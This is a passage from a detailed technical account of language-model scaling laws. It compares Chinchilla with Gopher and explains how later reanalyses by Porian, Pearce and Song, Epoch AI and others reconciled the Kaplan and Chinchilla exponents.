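The largest IsoFLOP budget was 3 × 10^21 FLOPs, and Gopher's was about 190 times as large, so the recommendations for a budget like Gopher's were extrapolations. To test them, DeepMind trained another model with roughly the same compute budget as Gopher. It had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many.

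The team chose 70 billion parameters, the top of the 40 to 70 billion range, for reasons of data and computational efficiency. The supply of text was a constraint. A model with 40 billion parameters would have needed about 2.4 trillion tokens, roughly the whole of MassiveText. Even with 1.4 trillion tokens, the team had to go through its main web collection 1.24 times and Wikipedia 3.4 times to keep its preferred mixture of sources.

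Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every test. Under the Kaplan law, it should have done clearly worse, because even the larger Gopher was too small for this budget.

| Test | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 67.6% | 60.0% |
| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 65.1% | 54.4% |
| RACE-h, reading comprehension | 82.3% | 71.6% |
| TriviaQA, no worked examples | 67.0% | 52.8% |
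| Natural Questions, five worked examples | 31.5% | 24.5% |
| LAMBADA, last word of a passage | 77.4% | 74.5% |
| Winogrande, common sense | 74.9% | 70.1% |
| HellaSwag, common sense | 80.8% | 79.2% |
| PIQA, common sense about physical objects | 81.8% | 81.8% |

On MMLU, Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 subjects, equally well in 2 and worse in 4, including college mathematics and formal logic. It also did worse on 4 of the 62 BIG-bench tasks. Its MMLU score already exceeded the 63.4 per cent that a group of 73 forecasters had expected the best model to reach by June 2023.

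Chinchilla's gains over Gopher were among the largest on factual questions. With a quarter of the parameters, it scored 14 percentage points higher on TriviaQA when answering from memory. At this scale, Gopher seems to have been limited more by the amount of training text than by its capacity to store facts. The gains on common-sense tests were smaller, and there was none on PIQA.

DeepMind's formula predicts that Chinchilla's loss should be about 0.05 nats lower than Gopher's. Chinchilla did predict text better on all 19 parts of the Pile, a public collection of test texts, that the team compared. On the Pile's web pages, its loss was 0.667 bits per byte against Gopher's 0.691. At the 4.2 bytes per token that Rae and colleagues measured for web text, that difference is about 0.07 nats per token, slightly more than the formula predicts. (It is also a reminder of how much a few hundredths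 of a nat can matter, since this gap went with 7.6 percentage points on MMLU.)

Hoffmann and colleagues warned against relying too heavily on the text-prediction results. Chinchilla was trained on over four times as much text as Gopher, so its training data was more likely to include the test passages. They put more weight on MMLU, BIG-bench and similar tests, where they considered such leakage less of a concern.

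### Other differences between the two models

Gopher and Chinchilla share a dataset and a basic architecture. Both have 80 layers, though Chinchilla's are half as wide. But DeepMind also made changes beyond model size and the amount of training text, based on what it had learned from Gopher.

The change most likely to have affected the result is the switch of optimiser. DeepMind trained Gopher with Adam and Chinchilla with AdamW, a variant that shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, separately from the gradient update. In tests on models with 417 million and 1.4 billion parameters, AdamW gave a lower final loss. It overtook Adam only about 80 per cent of the way through the training schedule, so a comparison halfway through would have favoured Adam.

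Chinchilla also differed from Gopher in numerical precision. DeepMind kept a 32-bit copy of Chinchilla's parameters to avoid the lost updates that had affected Gopher. Rae and colleagues had found that this removed the problem in a 417-million-parameter model and used only slightly more memory. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the old optimiser and precision with the new ones on a 680-million-parameter model. The new combination was clearly better, so some of Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher must come from it.

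The tokeniser and the mix of sources changed less. About 94 per cent of the vocabulary stayed the same, but the new tokeniser no longer normalised characters. The old one had turned superscripts into ordinary digits, for instance, and the team found that removing this step helped particularly with mathematics and chemistry. Books rose from 27 to 30 per cent of the training text, and the main web collection fell from 48 to 45 per cent. Chinchilla's peak learning rate was 2.5 times Gopher's.

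The computation wasn't exactly equal either. By the 6ND formula, Chinchilla used 5.9 × 10^23 FLOPs, 17 per cent more than Gopher's 5.0 × 10^23. *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), a summary on DeepMind's website, gives 1.3 trillion tokens for Chinchilla instead of 1.4 trillion, which would reduce the difference to 8 per cent. Even the larger difference matters little, because the loss formula predicts that 17 per cent more computation would lower the loss by only about 0.005 nats.

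To separate the effect of the allocation from that of the other changes, DeepMind would have had to do another large run, retraining Gopher with the new settings. The pair of models trained at 10^21 FLOPs partly makes up for the lack of such a run. It is a much cleaner comparison, and the smaller model did better there too.

### What one pair of large runs can establish

Hoffmann and colleagues listed two limitations: they had only two comparable runs at large scale, and they had not tested sizes in between. They had trained Chinchilla only once. Two points on an IsoFLOP curve show which model has the lower loss, but not where the minimum is. A model with 40 or 100 billion parameters might have beaten both models.

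A rough calculation shows how tightly the pair constrains the exponent. At 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs, the Kaplan law and DeepMind's envelope both give a best size of about 1 billion parameters. At Gopher's budget, which is 4,800 times as large, the best size would be 69 billion parameters with an exponent of 0.50 and 487 billion with an exponent of 0.73. By DeepMind's formula, models with 70 and 280 billion parameters would perform equally well if the best size were about 140 billion, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.58.

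Chinchilla's win therefore suggests that a is below 0.58 over this range. The result fairly clearly rules out 0.73 but doesn't show whether a is closer to 0.46, 0.50 or 0.55. The evidence for a value near 0.50 comes from the small runs, and the large run shows that the extrapolation from them was not badly wrong.

The other improvements seem unlikely to have produced Chinchilla's win under the Kaplan law. If the best size were 487 billion parameters and the loss curve around it had the shape given by DeepMind's formula, Chinchilla would have started about 0.04 nats behind Gopher. To end about 0.07 nats ahead, it would have needed some 0.11 nats from the optimiser, the precision and the tokeniser. By the same formula, gaining that much from computation alone would take more than a tenfold increase. The changes clearly helped, and a contribution smaller than 0.11 nats is quite possible. It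 would loosen the limit of 0.58 somewhat.

Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, soon did better than Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that PaLM had used about five times Chinchilla's computation and that, under their scaling law, it should do better despite splitting that computation poorly between parameters and data. They put its training data at 768 billion tokens and recommended 140 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens for the same budget.

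DeepMind's formula predicts that PaLM's loss would be about 0.016 nats below Chinchilla's if both had trained on DeepMind's data, and that the recommended model's loss would be about 0.046 nats below. On this estimate, Google got roughly a third of the improvement possible with its extra computation. Nobody trained the recommended model to test the prediction.

### Nine times as many steps

Chinchilla's allocation has a cost that a count of FLOPs doesn't show: it needed far more sequential training steps.

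DeepMind trained Gopher with batches of 3 million tokens and doubled them to 6 million midway through. For Chinchilla, the batches were 1.5 million and then 3 million. If the change came after half the tokens in each case, the numbers of steps are

Gopher: 150 billion/3 million + 150 billion/6 million = 50,000 + 25,000 = 75,000,

Chinchilla: 700 billion/1.5 million + 700 billion/3 million ≈ 467,000 + 233,000 = 700,000.

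Chinchilla therefore took about 9.3 times as many steps. (If the change came after half the steps instead, both totals are lower, but the ratio is the same.) Each step took about an eighth of the computation, because Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and half as many tokens per batch. Multiplying the two ratios gives the 17 per cent difference in total computation.

The length of a training run in days depends on the hardware. Rae and colleagues report that Gopher trained for 920 hours on 4,096 of Google's TPUv3 chips, or about 44 seconds per step. If the same chips had run at the same efficiency, a Chinchilla step would have taken about 5.5 seconds and the whole run about 45 days, compared with 38 for Gopher. Equal efficiency is a generous assumption for small batches, because the shares of Gopher's time spent on coordinating groups of chips and on the optimiser roughly doubled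 when the batch was 3 million tokens instead of 6 million. But a model a quarter of Gopher's size needs less splitting across chips.

Only part of the ninefold increase in training steps comes from the allocation. The extra text multiplied the number of steps by 4.7, and DeepMind's choice of smaller batches doubled it. The team cited research suggesting that larger batches than theirs would work, so they could probably have used fewer steps.

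Still, the Chinchilla law makes it harder to avoid a large number of sequential training steps. OpenAI's fits had implied that a thousandfold increase in computation, C, would need only about 1.2 times as many steps. If the data grows as C^0.5 and the batch size grows only at OpenAI's estimated rate of C^0.24, the same increase needs about six times as many.

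## Small experiments that reproduce both laws

In 2024, Porian and colleagues looked for the causes of the gap between the two laws. They reproduced OpenAI's result on small models, then corrected one setting at a time until they obtained DeepMind's. Their largest model had 901 million parameters, and the whole project used about 3 × 10^21 FLOPs, as much as a single run at DeepMind's largest IsoFLOP budget.

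### Sixteen sizes and twelve budgets

The group did more than 900 training runs with a design based on Llama, Meta's family of open models. The models came in 16 sizes, starting at 5 million parameters, with each size roughly 1.4 times the one before. The runs used two datasets. OpenWebText2 has about 30 billion tokens gathered through Reddit and resembles the text OpenAI had used. RefinedWeb has about 600 billion tokens from a web crawl and resembles the largest part of DeepMind's collection.

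The group used 12 compute budgets, doubling from 1.25 × 10^16 to 2.56 × 10^19 FLOPs. At each one, they drew an IsoFLOP curve and interpolated to find its lowest point. To estimate the uncertainty of that point, they repeatedly added random noise to the losses, about as large as the variation they had measured between repeated runs, and found the minimum again each time. They then fitted a power law through the 12 best model sizes, giving more weight to the more certain ones.

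The table shows how the exponent a changed. Each row keeps the corrections above it, except that the last one drops the learning-rate decay again.

| Set-up | a, RefinedWeb | a, OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's settings | 0.835 | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Output layer counted | 0.706 | 0.699 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened | 0.602 | 0.603 | 7 to 50 |
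| Decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimiser tuned for each size, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 14 to 16 |

The right comparison for the first row is 0.88, the exponent on OpenAI's raw curves, because that row has no correction for batch size. The last column shows the same change in the best ratio of tokens to parameters, which varies almost 200-fold over the 12 budgets with OpenAI's settings but hardly at all with everything corrected.

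### The missing output layer

OpenAI left the embedding table out of its counts of parameters and computation. This is reasonable for computation, because looking up a row in a table takes no multiplications. But the output layer takes one multiplication per parameter for each token. Porian and colleagues suggest that OpenAI left out this layer too because its models used the same matrix for the embedding table and the output layer.

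The layer's size is the model's width times the vocabulary size, so it grows more slowly than the rest of the model. The smallest of the 16 models has a width of 96 and a vocabulary of about 50,000. The layer holds 4.8 million of its 5.2 million parameters. OpenAI's count puts this model at 0.33 million parameters and a sixteenth of its real computation. For the largest model, the count is only 8 per cent too low.

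Leaving out the output layer raises the exponent in two ways. First, it stretches the range of model sizes. N grows 174-fold from the smallest model to the largest if it includes the output layer, and about 2,500-fold if it doesn't. The range of computation widens too, but proportionally less, because computation also depends on the number of tokens. Relabelling the same runs would turn an exponent of 0.706 into about 0.78. The rest of the rise probably comes from picking different runs as the best. Because the count greatly understates the computation tiny models use, the best choice at a small compute budget appears to be a tiny model trained on a huge amount of text.

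### A warmup longer than the training run

OpenAI's warmup lasted 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, which is a small part of a run of 131 billion tokens. But at 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 5 million parameters needs only about 100 million tokens, or about 200 steps at OpenAI's batch size. By then the learning rate has reached only 7 per cent of its peak, and the model has barely begun to learn.

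At the smallest of the 12 budgets, even the smallest model stops about a quarter of the way through the warmup. A larger model gets fewer tokens and stops at an even lower learning rate, so small models trained for longer look best. Once the budget is large enough for the best run to get past the warmup, that run needs little more text than before, and most of the extra computation can go into a larger model. The apparent best size therefore starts too low and grows too fast as the budget increases.

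Porian and colleagues replaced the fixed warmup with one that lasts N tokens, where N is the model's parameter count. They checked this rule on a model with 108 million parameters, trained on 2.1 billion tokens. Warmups of between N and 4N tokens gave losses within 0.01 nats of each other. A warmup of 16N, or 1.7 billion tokens, which is close to OpenAI's, raised the loss by 0.05 nats.

### Too few steps for small models

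Even with a short warmup, the smallest models train for only a few hundred steps at their best training length when each batch has 524,288 tokens. OpenAI had corrected for this problem by calculation. Porian and colleagues instead searched for good settings directly, using 642 training runs on RefinedWeb with models of up to about 220 million parameters.

They varied the batch size, the learning rate and β2, a setting of the AdamW optimiser. AdamW scales each parameter's update using a running average of its squared gradients, and β2 controls how many past steps the average covers. A β2 of 0.95, a common value, covers roughly the last 20 steps, and 0.999 covers roughly the last 1,000. Gradients from small batches are noisy, so they need a longer average. When the group first kept β2 at 0.95, small batches did badly, which would have hidden most of the benefit of using them.

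The best batch size and learning rate followed power laws in the model size. These give batches of about 41,000 tokens and a learning rate of 0.013 for the smallest model, and 1.3 million tokens and 0.0024 for the largest. With the smaller batches, the smallest model trains for about 2,500 steps on the same text instead of 200. These settings lowered the exponent relating the best model size to compute to 0.497. At Chinchilla's compute budget, which is more than 20,000 times the largest budget in the fit, the fitted law predicted a model size within 15 per cent of Chinchilla's.

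The group also trained the model with 901 million parameters on 14 billion tokens, about three times the largest budget in the grid. Its loss matched the predicted trend. They tried 12 other combinations of batch size and learning rate at that scale, and none did better than the combination given by the rule.

### Decay lowers the loss without moving the best size

Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed OpenAI's exponent partly on learning-rate schedules that were much too long for the runs. To test this, Porian and colleagues trained a separate run for every combination of model and budget, with a learning-rate decay that ended when the run did. This lowered the exponent from 0.602 to 0.571.

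The last row of the table is stronger evidence. Those runs have no decay, and their exponent is 0.497. If missing decay had made OpenAI's exponent too high, these runs should have given a high exponent too.

Decay still lowered the loss substantially in these experiments, and by more at larger budgets. But it helped all models at a given budget about equally, so it didn't change which of them was best. The long warmup and the large batches did change the ranking because they hurt some models at a given budget far more than others, mostly at small budgets.

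DeepMind's schedule test is consistent with this, because it measured only the loss of a given model. A comparison that mixes decayed and undecayed runs could still be misleading, because it would favor the decayed runs.

DeepMind's explanation can be read more generously, because a learning-rate schedule includes the warmup, which did turn out to matter. Porian and colleagues consider this reading but reject it, because DeepMind varied only the decay in its test and later writers took the claim to be about decay. DeepMind's second explanation, that OpenAI's models were too small, also needs qualifying. Models with fewer than a billion parameters produced an exponent of 0.497, so small models don't produce a high exponent by themselves, although the other errors are largest in them.

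Leaving the output layer out of the count makes the computation look too low, while the long warmup and large batches make the loss too high. These errors nearly cancelled on a graph of the best loss against computation, so the curve for OpenAI's settings almost matched the curve for the fully tuned models. OpenAI's predictions of loss could therefore look accurate even though its advice on model size was wrong, which helps to explain why nobody noticed the mistake.

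### The share of each factor

The exponent falls by 0.338 from the top of the table to the bottom, with drops of 0.129 at the output layer step, 0.104 at the warmup step, 0.031 at the decay step and 0.074 at the tuning step. The last figure understates the effect of tuning, because that step also removed the decay. Compared with the corrected-warmup runs, which also had practically no decay, tuning lowers the exponent by 0.105.

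The order of the changes could also matter. In a separate experiment, Porian and colleagues tuned the optimiser first and kept OpenAI's parameter count and warmup, which gave 0.717. Tuning then accounts for 0.118, fairly close to 0.105. They published no run with the warmup corrected before the output layer, so it is less certain how much each of those two corrections contributes. Both errors affect the smallest models most, and correcting one may well change the other's effect.

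OpenAI's published 0.73 already included a correction for batch size, so the output layer and the warmup are most of what remains to explain. (The parameter count is also where Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, put much of the blame.)

### Was the answer built into the tuning?

Every model in the sweep trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind recommends. The settings might therefore favour runs near that ratio, which would make the result circular. Porian and colleagues raise this objection and give two replies.

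First, they argue that better tuning would barely improve small models trained on more text than this. These models already had enough steps under the original settings, which was why those settings favoured them at small budgets. Second, they used losses from partway through the sweep to estimate the best settings for ratios between 2 and 20. For models above 15 million parameters and ratios above 10, the settings they had used raised the loss by less than 0.01 nats compared with the estimated best settings. Correcting for this moved the exponent away from OpenAI's value by less than 0.032.

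The second reply is good evidence for ratios below 20 but much weaker evidence for ratios above it. The sweep had no data there, so the group assumed that imperfect settings do more harm as the ratio rises above 20, just as they do when it falls below, and went no further than 30. If perfect tuning helped long runs more than short ones, the best ratio could be somewhat higher than 14 to 16. Getting back to an exponent of 0.7 this way would be harder, because the benefit would have to change greatly from one budget to the next.

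The other main limitation is scale, since the experiments were about as large as OpenAI's and much smaller than DeepMind's. The researchers expect all three errors to fade as models grow, because the output layer becomes a negligible part of the model, a fixed warmup becomes a small part of the run, and the loss becomes less sensitive to the optimiser's settings. They also measured only the loss in pre-training, so their results provide little evidence about which allocation gives the most capable model.

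### Later sweeps on text

Meta ran one of the largest later sweeps to choose the size of its biggest Llama 3 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes IsoFLOP curves from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOPs, using models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters. The best number of tokens grew as C^0.53, so a is about 0.47. At 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, the fitted optimum was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter. Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens.

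That ratio is twice the usual rule, but most of the difference comes from extrapolation. If a is 0.47, the best ratio grows as C^0.06, so a ratio of 41 corresponds to about 25 at 10^22 FLOPs, the largest budget Meta tested. An exponent only 0.03 below 0.5 is enough to raise the ratio from about 25 to 41 when computation grows by a factor of 3,800.

Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) found a higher exponent in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, which compares a recurrent architecture with ordinary transformers. For the transformers, trained at budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^20 FLOPs, a was 0.575. They point out that this nearly equals the 0.571 that Porian and colleagues found with matched decay but without tuning for each size. Beck and colleagues trained their own models the same way because full tuning would have taken too much compute.

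The explanation isn't entirely convincing, despite the striking match. The largest of these budgets is 23 times the largest in the earlier grid, and poor tuning should matter less at that scale. Meta also used one batch size per budget, with learning rates chosen by model size, and got 0.47. Different text or the longer passages in Beck's experiments (8,192 tokens) may have contributed.

Text quality is another possible cause. The Chinese company DeepSeek ran its own tuned IsoFLOP experiments for its first large language model, published in 2024. According to Porian and colleagues, DeepSeek's main dataset gave an exponent similar to DeepMind's, while OpenWebText2 gave 0.578. DeepSeek attributed the higher value to better text, from which a larger model could presumably learn more per token. Porian's group got 0.518 on the same dataset and suspected that repeated data had raised DeepSeek's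 figure. OpenWebText2 is small, so DeepSeek's larger runs probably went through it several times.

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) offers a rough check on DeepSeek's quality explanation. It fits DeepMind's formula to runs on FineWeb, a public web collection, and on FineWeb-Edu, a more heavily filtered version. The fitted exponents give a ≈ 0.59 for FineWeb and 0.56 for FineWeb-Edu. If better text favoured larger models, FineWeb-Edu should have the higher value. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the difference is small and the fits rest on only 60 and 53 runs.

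Changing the kind of model does not necessarily change the exponent much. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found a = 0.51 for diffusion language models, which learn to recover text from a corrupted version instead of always predicting the next token. For models of chemical notation, however, the optimal size seems to grow faster with compute. In *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025), the best model had 2.5 million parameters at 3 × 10^15 FLOPs and 700 million at 10^19, which implies an exponent of about 0.69.

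### Why the best ratio varies so much

Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *MiniCPM*, found a ratio of 192 tokens per parameter, much larger than DeepMind's. They trained six models with 40 million to 2 billion parameters, using a schedule with a warmup, a long stretch at a constant learning rate, and a short decay over roughly the last tenth of the run. Scaling experiments need less compute with this schedule because many short decays can start from different points in a single long run, and each gives the loss of a complete run ending there.

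Their fit of DeepMind's formula gave α = 0.29 and β = 0.23, so a is about 0.44. That exponent is unremarkable, but the ratio is almost ten times DeepMind's.

| Sweep | Exponent a | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 0.44 | 192 on average |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 0.47 | 41 at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs |
| *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* | 0.51 | 80 at 1.1 × 10^23 |
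| *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, FineWeb-Edu | 0.56 | 9 at 10^19 |
| *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, FineWeb | 0.59 | 9 at 10^19 |
| *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* | 0.69 | 80 at 3 × 10^15, 3 at 10^19 |

Hu and colleagues attribute their ratio to a more modern configuration than DeepMind's. As support, they roughly estimate a ratio of 70 to 100 tokens per parameter from Llama 2's published loss curves. Porian and colleagues reply that their own models include most of Llama 2's improvements, yet their results still agree with DeepMind's.

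A simpler problem is that the MiniCPM runs covered only 10 to 60 tokens per parameter, and the supposed optimum is more than three times the highest of these ratios. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) explain why this is risky in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*. If every run has nearly the same ratio, the size term A/N^α and the data term B/D^β shrink together as the models grow. Many different pairs of A and B then fit the measurements equally well but imply very different allocations. Runs with widely spread ratios let researchers estimate the two terms separately.

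The group derived a test for this from the ratios alone, in which a design needs a score of at least 1. DeepMind's runs, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, score 5.55. The MiniCPM runs score 0.30. (A failing score means that the split between size and data is poorly determined, not that the fit is useless for predicting loss.)

In experiments on Wikipedia text, with models of at most 77 million parameters, Kricheli and colleagues got an exponent of 0.36 from runs at 12 ratios between 1 and 5, and 0.68 from a full grid of model and dataset sizes. Neither is a good estimate of the true exponent, since the second fit put the floor on the loss at zero, which can't be right for text. But the difference shows how much the estimate can change when only the choice of runs changes. The evidence for grids is weaker outside the group's own experiments, since on public runs from other laboratories they predicted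 held-out losses no better than designs with a few fixed ratios.

The formula itself may also be at fault. DeepMind's version adds a size term and a data term, so the benefit of a larger model doesn't depend on how much text it gets. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this at Meta on 134 runs of their own and on 404 runs from *Predictable Scale* (2025). Growing the model and the data together lowered the loss more than the separate gains would suggest. They proposed

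L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k,

which reduces to DeepMind's formula when k is 1. On their own grid, both formulas did well in the middle, but for three much larger runs the average error fell from 5.2 per cent with DeepMind's formula to 0.7 per cent with the new one.

The best allocation still has the exponent a = β/(α+β), but the fitted constants are different. At the budgets of the largest current models, the best ratios from the two formulas differ by a factor of 100, and the new formula follows the measured optimum more closely. This is a good reason to prefer IsoFLOP minima to a fitted formula when extrapolating a long way. Even a small change of formula can matter. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) refits DeepMind's runs with the exponents fixed in advance so that size and data must grow equally. The refit gives 36 tokens per parameter, while the constants from a simpler version of the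 same fit imply 24.

Some of the variation is real, because the best ratio of tokens to parameters depends on the data. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) tested this for programs. At 5.36 × 10^21 FLOPs, a model with about 2.4 billion parameters, trained on 150 tokens per parameter, reached a clearly lower loss than a model with about 6.7 billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

For ordinary text, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is hard to measure because IsoFLOP curves are flat near the minimum. By DeepMind's formula, even a ratio ten times too high raises the avoidable loss by only 6 to 7 per cent. Meta found that its curves became flatter as the budget grew and concluded that small changes in the allocation would hardly affect its largest model. The chemical models are a more extreme case. Their best ratio fell from 80 to about 3, yet training every model on 20 tokens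 per parameter kept the loss within 1 per cent of the best.

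## What reanalysis and theory could recover without new large runs

Porian and colleagues trained hundreds of models to find out what had gone wrong in OpenAI's analysis. Other researchers worked mainly from numbers OpenAI and DeepMind had already published, or from mathematics alone. They corrected one of DeepMind's three estimates and explained part of the gap between the two laws. But nearly all of them started from DeepMind's 2022 results, so their success is only indirect evidence of what someone could have worked out in 2020.

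### Refitting DeepMind's runs from a graph

DeepMind's fitted formula gave an estimate of 0.46 for a, while its other two methods gave 0.49 and 0.50. In April 2024, four researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, published *Chinchilla Scaling*, which traced the disagreement to a numerical mistake.

The Epoch AI team did not have DeepMind's data, but the 2022 paper contains a scatter plot with one point for each run. A point's position gives the model's size and training computation, and its colour gives the loss. The team saved the plot as a vector file, read off the coordinates and matched the colours to the scale beside it. The scale has 256 colours, so the recovered losses are accurate to about 0.01 nats. The team recovered 245 of the 400 or more runs this way. It excluded five models trained on very little text for their size, whose losses were up to 70 per cent higher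 than those of other models with similar budgets, and fitted DeepMind's formula to the other 240.

| Constant | DeepMind's fit | Epoch AI's fit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 125 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| a = β/(α+β) | 0.456 | 0.513 | 0.02 |

The change in β matters most, because it moves a from below 0.5 to slightly above it. At Gopher's budget, the new constants give a model with 72 billion parameters trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, which almost exactly matches Chinchilla. The old constants gave 40 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens. All three of DeepMind's methods now give roughly 20 tokens per parameter at that scale.

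DeepMind's range for a, 0.454 to 0.455, had also looked too narrow. The Epoch AI team's standard error implies an 80 per cent interval about 0.05 wide, some 50 times wider than DeepMind's. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so DeepMind would have needed about 600,000 runs to get an interval that narrow.

After the first version of the paper came out, Sebastian Borgeaud of DeepMind explained the cause on Twitter, as the revised version reports. The fitting program had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. Averaging over several hundred runs made each improvement look several hundred times smaller, and because the program stops when improvements become small enough, it stopped before it reached the best fit. The same thing happened each time DeepMind refitted the formula to a random sample of its runs, so the constants hardly moved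 from their starting values and looked very certain.

Rounding β to 0.28 in print added a separate error, which inflates the data term by about 13 per cent for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. This error accounts for most of the visible misfit between the printed formula and the data, but even the unrounded constants fit significantly worse than the new constants.

The correction also affected other research. In a summary on its website, Epoch AI lists studies that had relied on the old constants, including work on the cost of running models, a widely read blog post about running out of training text, and several of its own papers.

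The new constants also change the interpretation of the comparison between Chinchilla and Gopher. The old constants predict that Chinchilla's loss would be 0.046 nats lower than Gopher's, and the new ones predict 0.026. The measured gap on web text was about 0.07. If the new constants are right, more of Chinchilla's advantage came from its better optimiser, numerical precision and tokeniser than the old formula implied.

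For budgets of 10^26 FLOPs or more, the new fit is still consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

### DeepMind's law in OpenAI's units

Pearce and Song assumed DeepMind's formula was true and asked what OpenAI would have found by measuring in its own way, on its own range of model sizes. Let N be the total number of parameters, which DeepMind used, and n the number without embeddings, which OpenAI used. The corresponding amounts of computation are C = 6ND and c = 6nD.

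1. They needed a formula linking the two counts. The parameters outside the embeddings grow as depth times width squared. If depth grows in step with width, n grows as the cube of the width, while the embedding table grows only in proportion to the width, or as n^(1/3). So N = n + ωn^(1/3), where ω is a constant. DeepMind's list of models gives ω ≈ 47,500, which means that embeddings make up half of a model when n is about 10 million.
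2. They put this into DeepMind's formula. With D = c/(6n), the loss becomes L = E + A/(n + ωn^(1/3))^α + B·(6n/c)^β.
3. They set the derivative with respect to n to zero, which gives the best n for each c. The result is a curve, not a power law. For very large models, N and n are nearly equal and the slope is the usual β/(α+β). For very small ones, N grows only as n^(1/3), so α is in effect divided by three and the slope is β/(α/3+β).
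4. They simulated loss curves for 20 models, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion by OpenAI's count, took the lowest loss at each value of c, and fitted a straight line on logarithmic axes.

The line had a slope of 0.74 with DeepMind's original constants and 0.78 with Epoch AI's, close to the 0.73 that OpenAI had published. So even if size and data should grow about equally, a study of small models that leaves embeddings out of the parameter count can produce something very like the Kaplan law.

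The straight line hides a lot of variation. Their formula for the slope, with Epoch AI's constants, gives the following values.

| Parameters without embeddings | Slope at that size |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.76 |
| 100,000 | 0.83 |
| 1 million | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 0.54 |

The slope rises in the middle because embeddings start to make up a smaller share of the model there, so a given percentage increase in n enlarges the whole model by a growing percentage. The slope then falls towards 0.51.

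This is an elegant argument, but it extrapolates DeepMind's formula a long way down. The smallest simulated model has about 0.44 million parameters with its embeddings, a hundredth of the smallest model on DeepMind's list, and 14 of the 20 simulated models are smaller than anything DeepMind trained. A slope that falls from 0.96 to 0.54 should also show up as a bend in OpenAI's results, to which OpenAI fitted a single power law. (Its other training problems may have hidden the bend.)

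The same approach helps explain why OpenAI and DeepMind related loss to computation differently. OpenAI found that loss falls as C^−0.057. DeepMind's formula implies an exponent of −0.155 or −0.178, depending on the constants, but this applies only to the loss above the floor E. When Pearce and Song left out the floor and used OpenAI's model sizes and way of counting parameters, they got exponents of −0.066 and −0.069. They suggest that OpenAI may have chosen a formula without a floor because it fits well over this range. They recommend that future studies count all parameters and include a floor.

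### A check on very small models

Pearce and Song also trained five models with between 0.8 and 4.6 million parameters on 262 or 524 million tokens from BookCorpus. The context length was only 16 tokens. Each model used the best of four learning rates, with no decay. The exponent was 0.49 counting all parameters and 0.74 excluding embeddings.

The agreement with 0.50 and 0.73 is surprisingly close for five models. With a vocabulary of 50,257 items, a model with 0.8 million parameters can't be more than about 16 units wide, so it consists almost entirely of embeddings. The experiment clearly shows that how parameters are counted can change the exponent, but it provides little evidence of how large the effect is in OpenAI's larger models.

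They then varied the training method, with all parameters counted.

| Training method | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| One learning rate for all models, no decay | 0.58 |
| Best learning rate for each model, no decay | 0.49 |
| Best learning rate, one run per model with decay | 0.46 |
| Best learning rate, six run lengths per model, each with its own decay | 0.49 |

The last two rows test DeepMind's explanation of OpenAI's result. If that explanation were right, matching the learning-rate decay to each run's length should have lowered the exponent, but the exponent rose slightly.

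Porian and colleagues, working independently at the same time, also found that the parameter count was the largest single cause, that an exponent near 0.5 doesn't depend on learning-rate decay, and that the learning rate has to suit each model.

Pearce and Song disagree with Porian and colleagues about how much the parameter count leaves unexplained. Pearce and Song reach OpenAI's corrected exponent of 0.73, and slightly exceed it, from the way parameters are counted alone. Porian and colleagues argue that warmup also mattered, and they try to explain OpenAI's raw exponent of 0.88, before the correction for batch size. An explanation that reaches only 0.73 accounts for the corrected figure but not for what produced the raw one.

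This may be partly because the simulation includes far smaller models than Porian and colleagues trained. Their study also used budgets about a thousand times as large and followed OpenAI's actual settings, so it is the better guide to how much each cause contributed. Pearce and Song call the two studies complementary and claim only to have found the main cause.

### How wrong the parameter counts could be

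The parameter counts in DeepMind's paper are uncertain too. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recalculated the sizes of all 50 models from their listed depths and widths, and none matched the printed figure. The average difference was 7.4 per cent and the largest was 15.2 per cent. A formula with five attention matrices per layer instead of the standard four reproduced 44 of the 50 figures, though the reason for the fifth is unclear.

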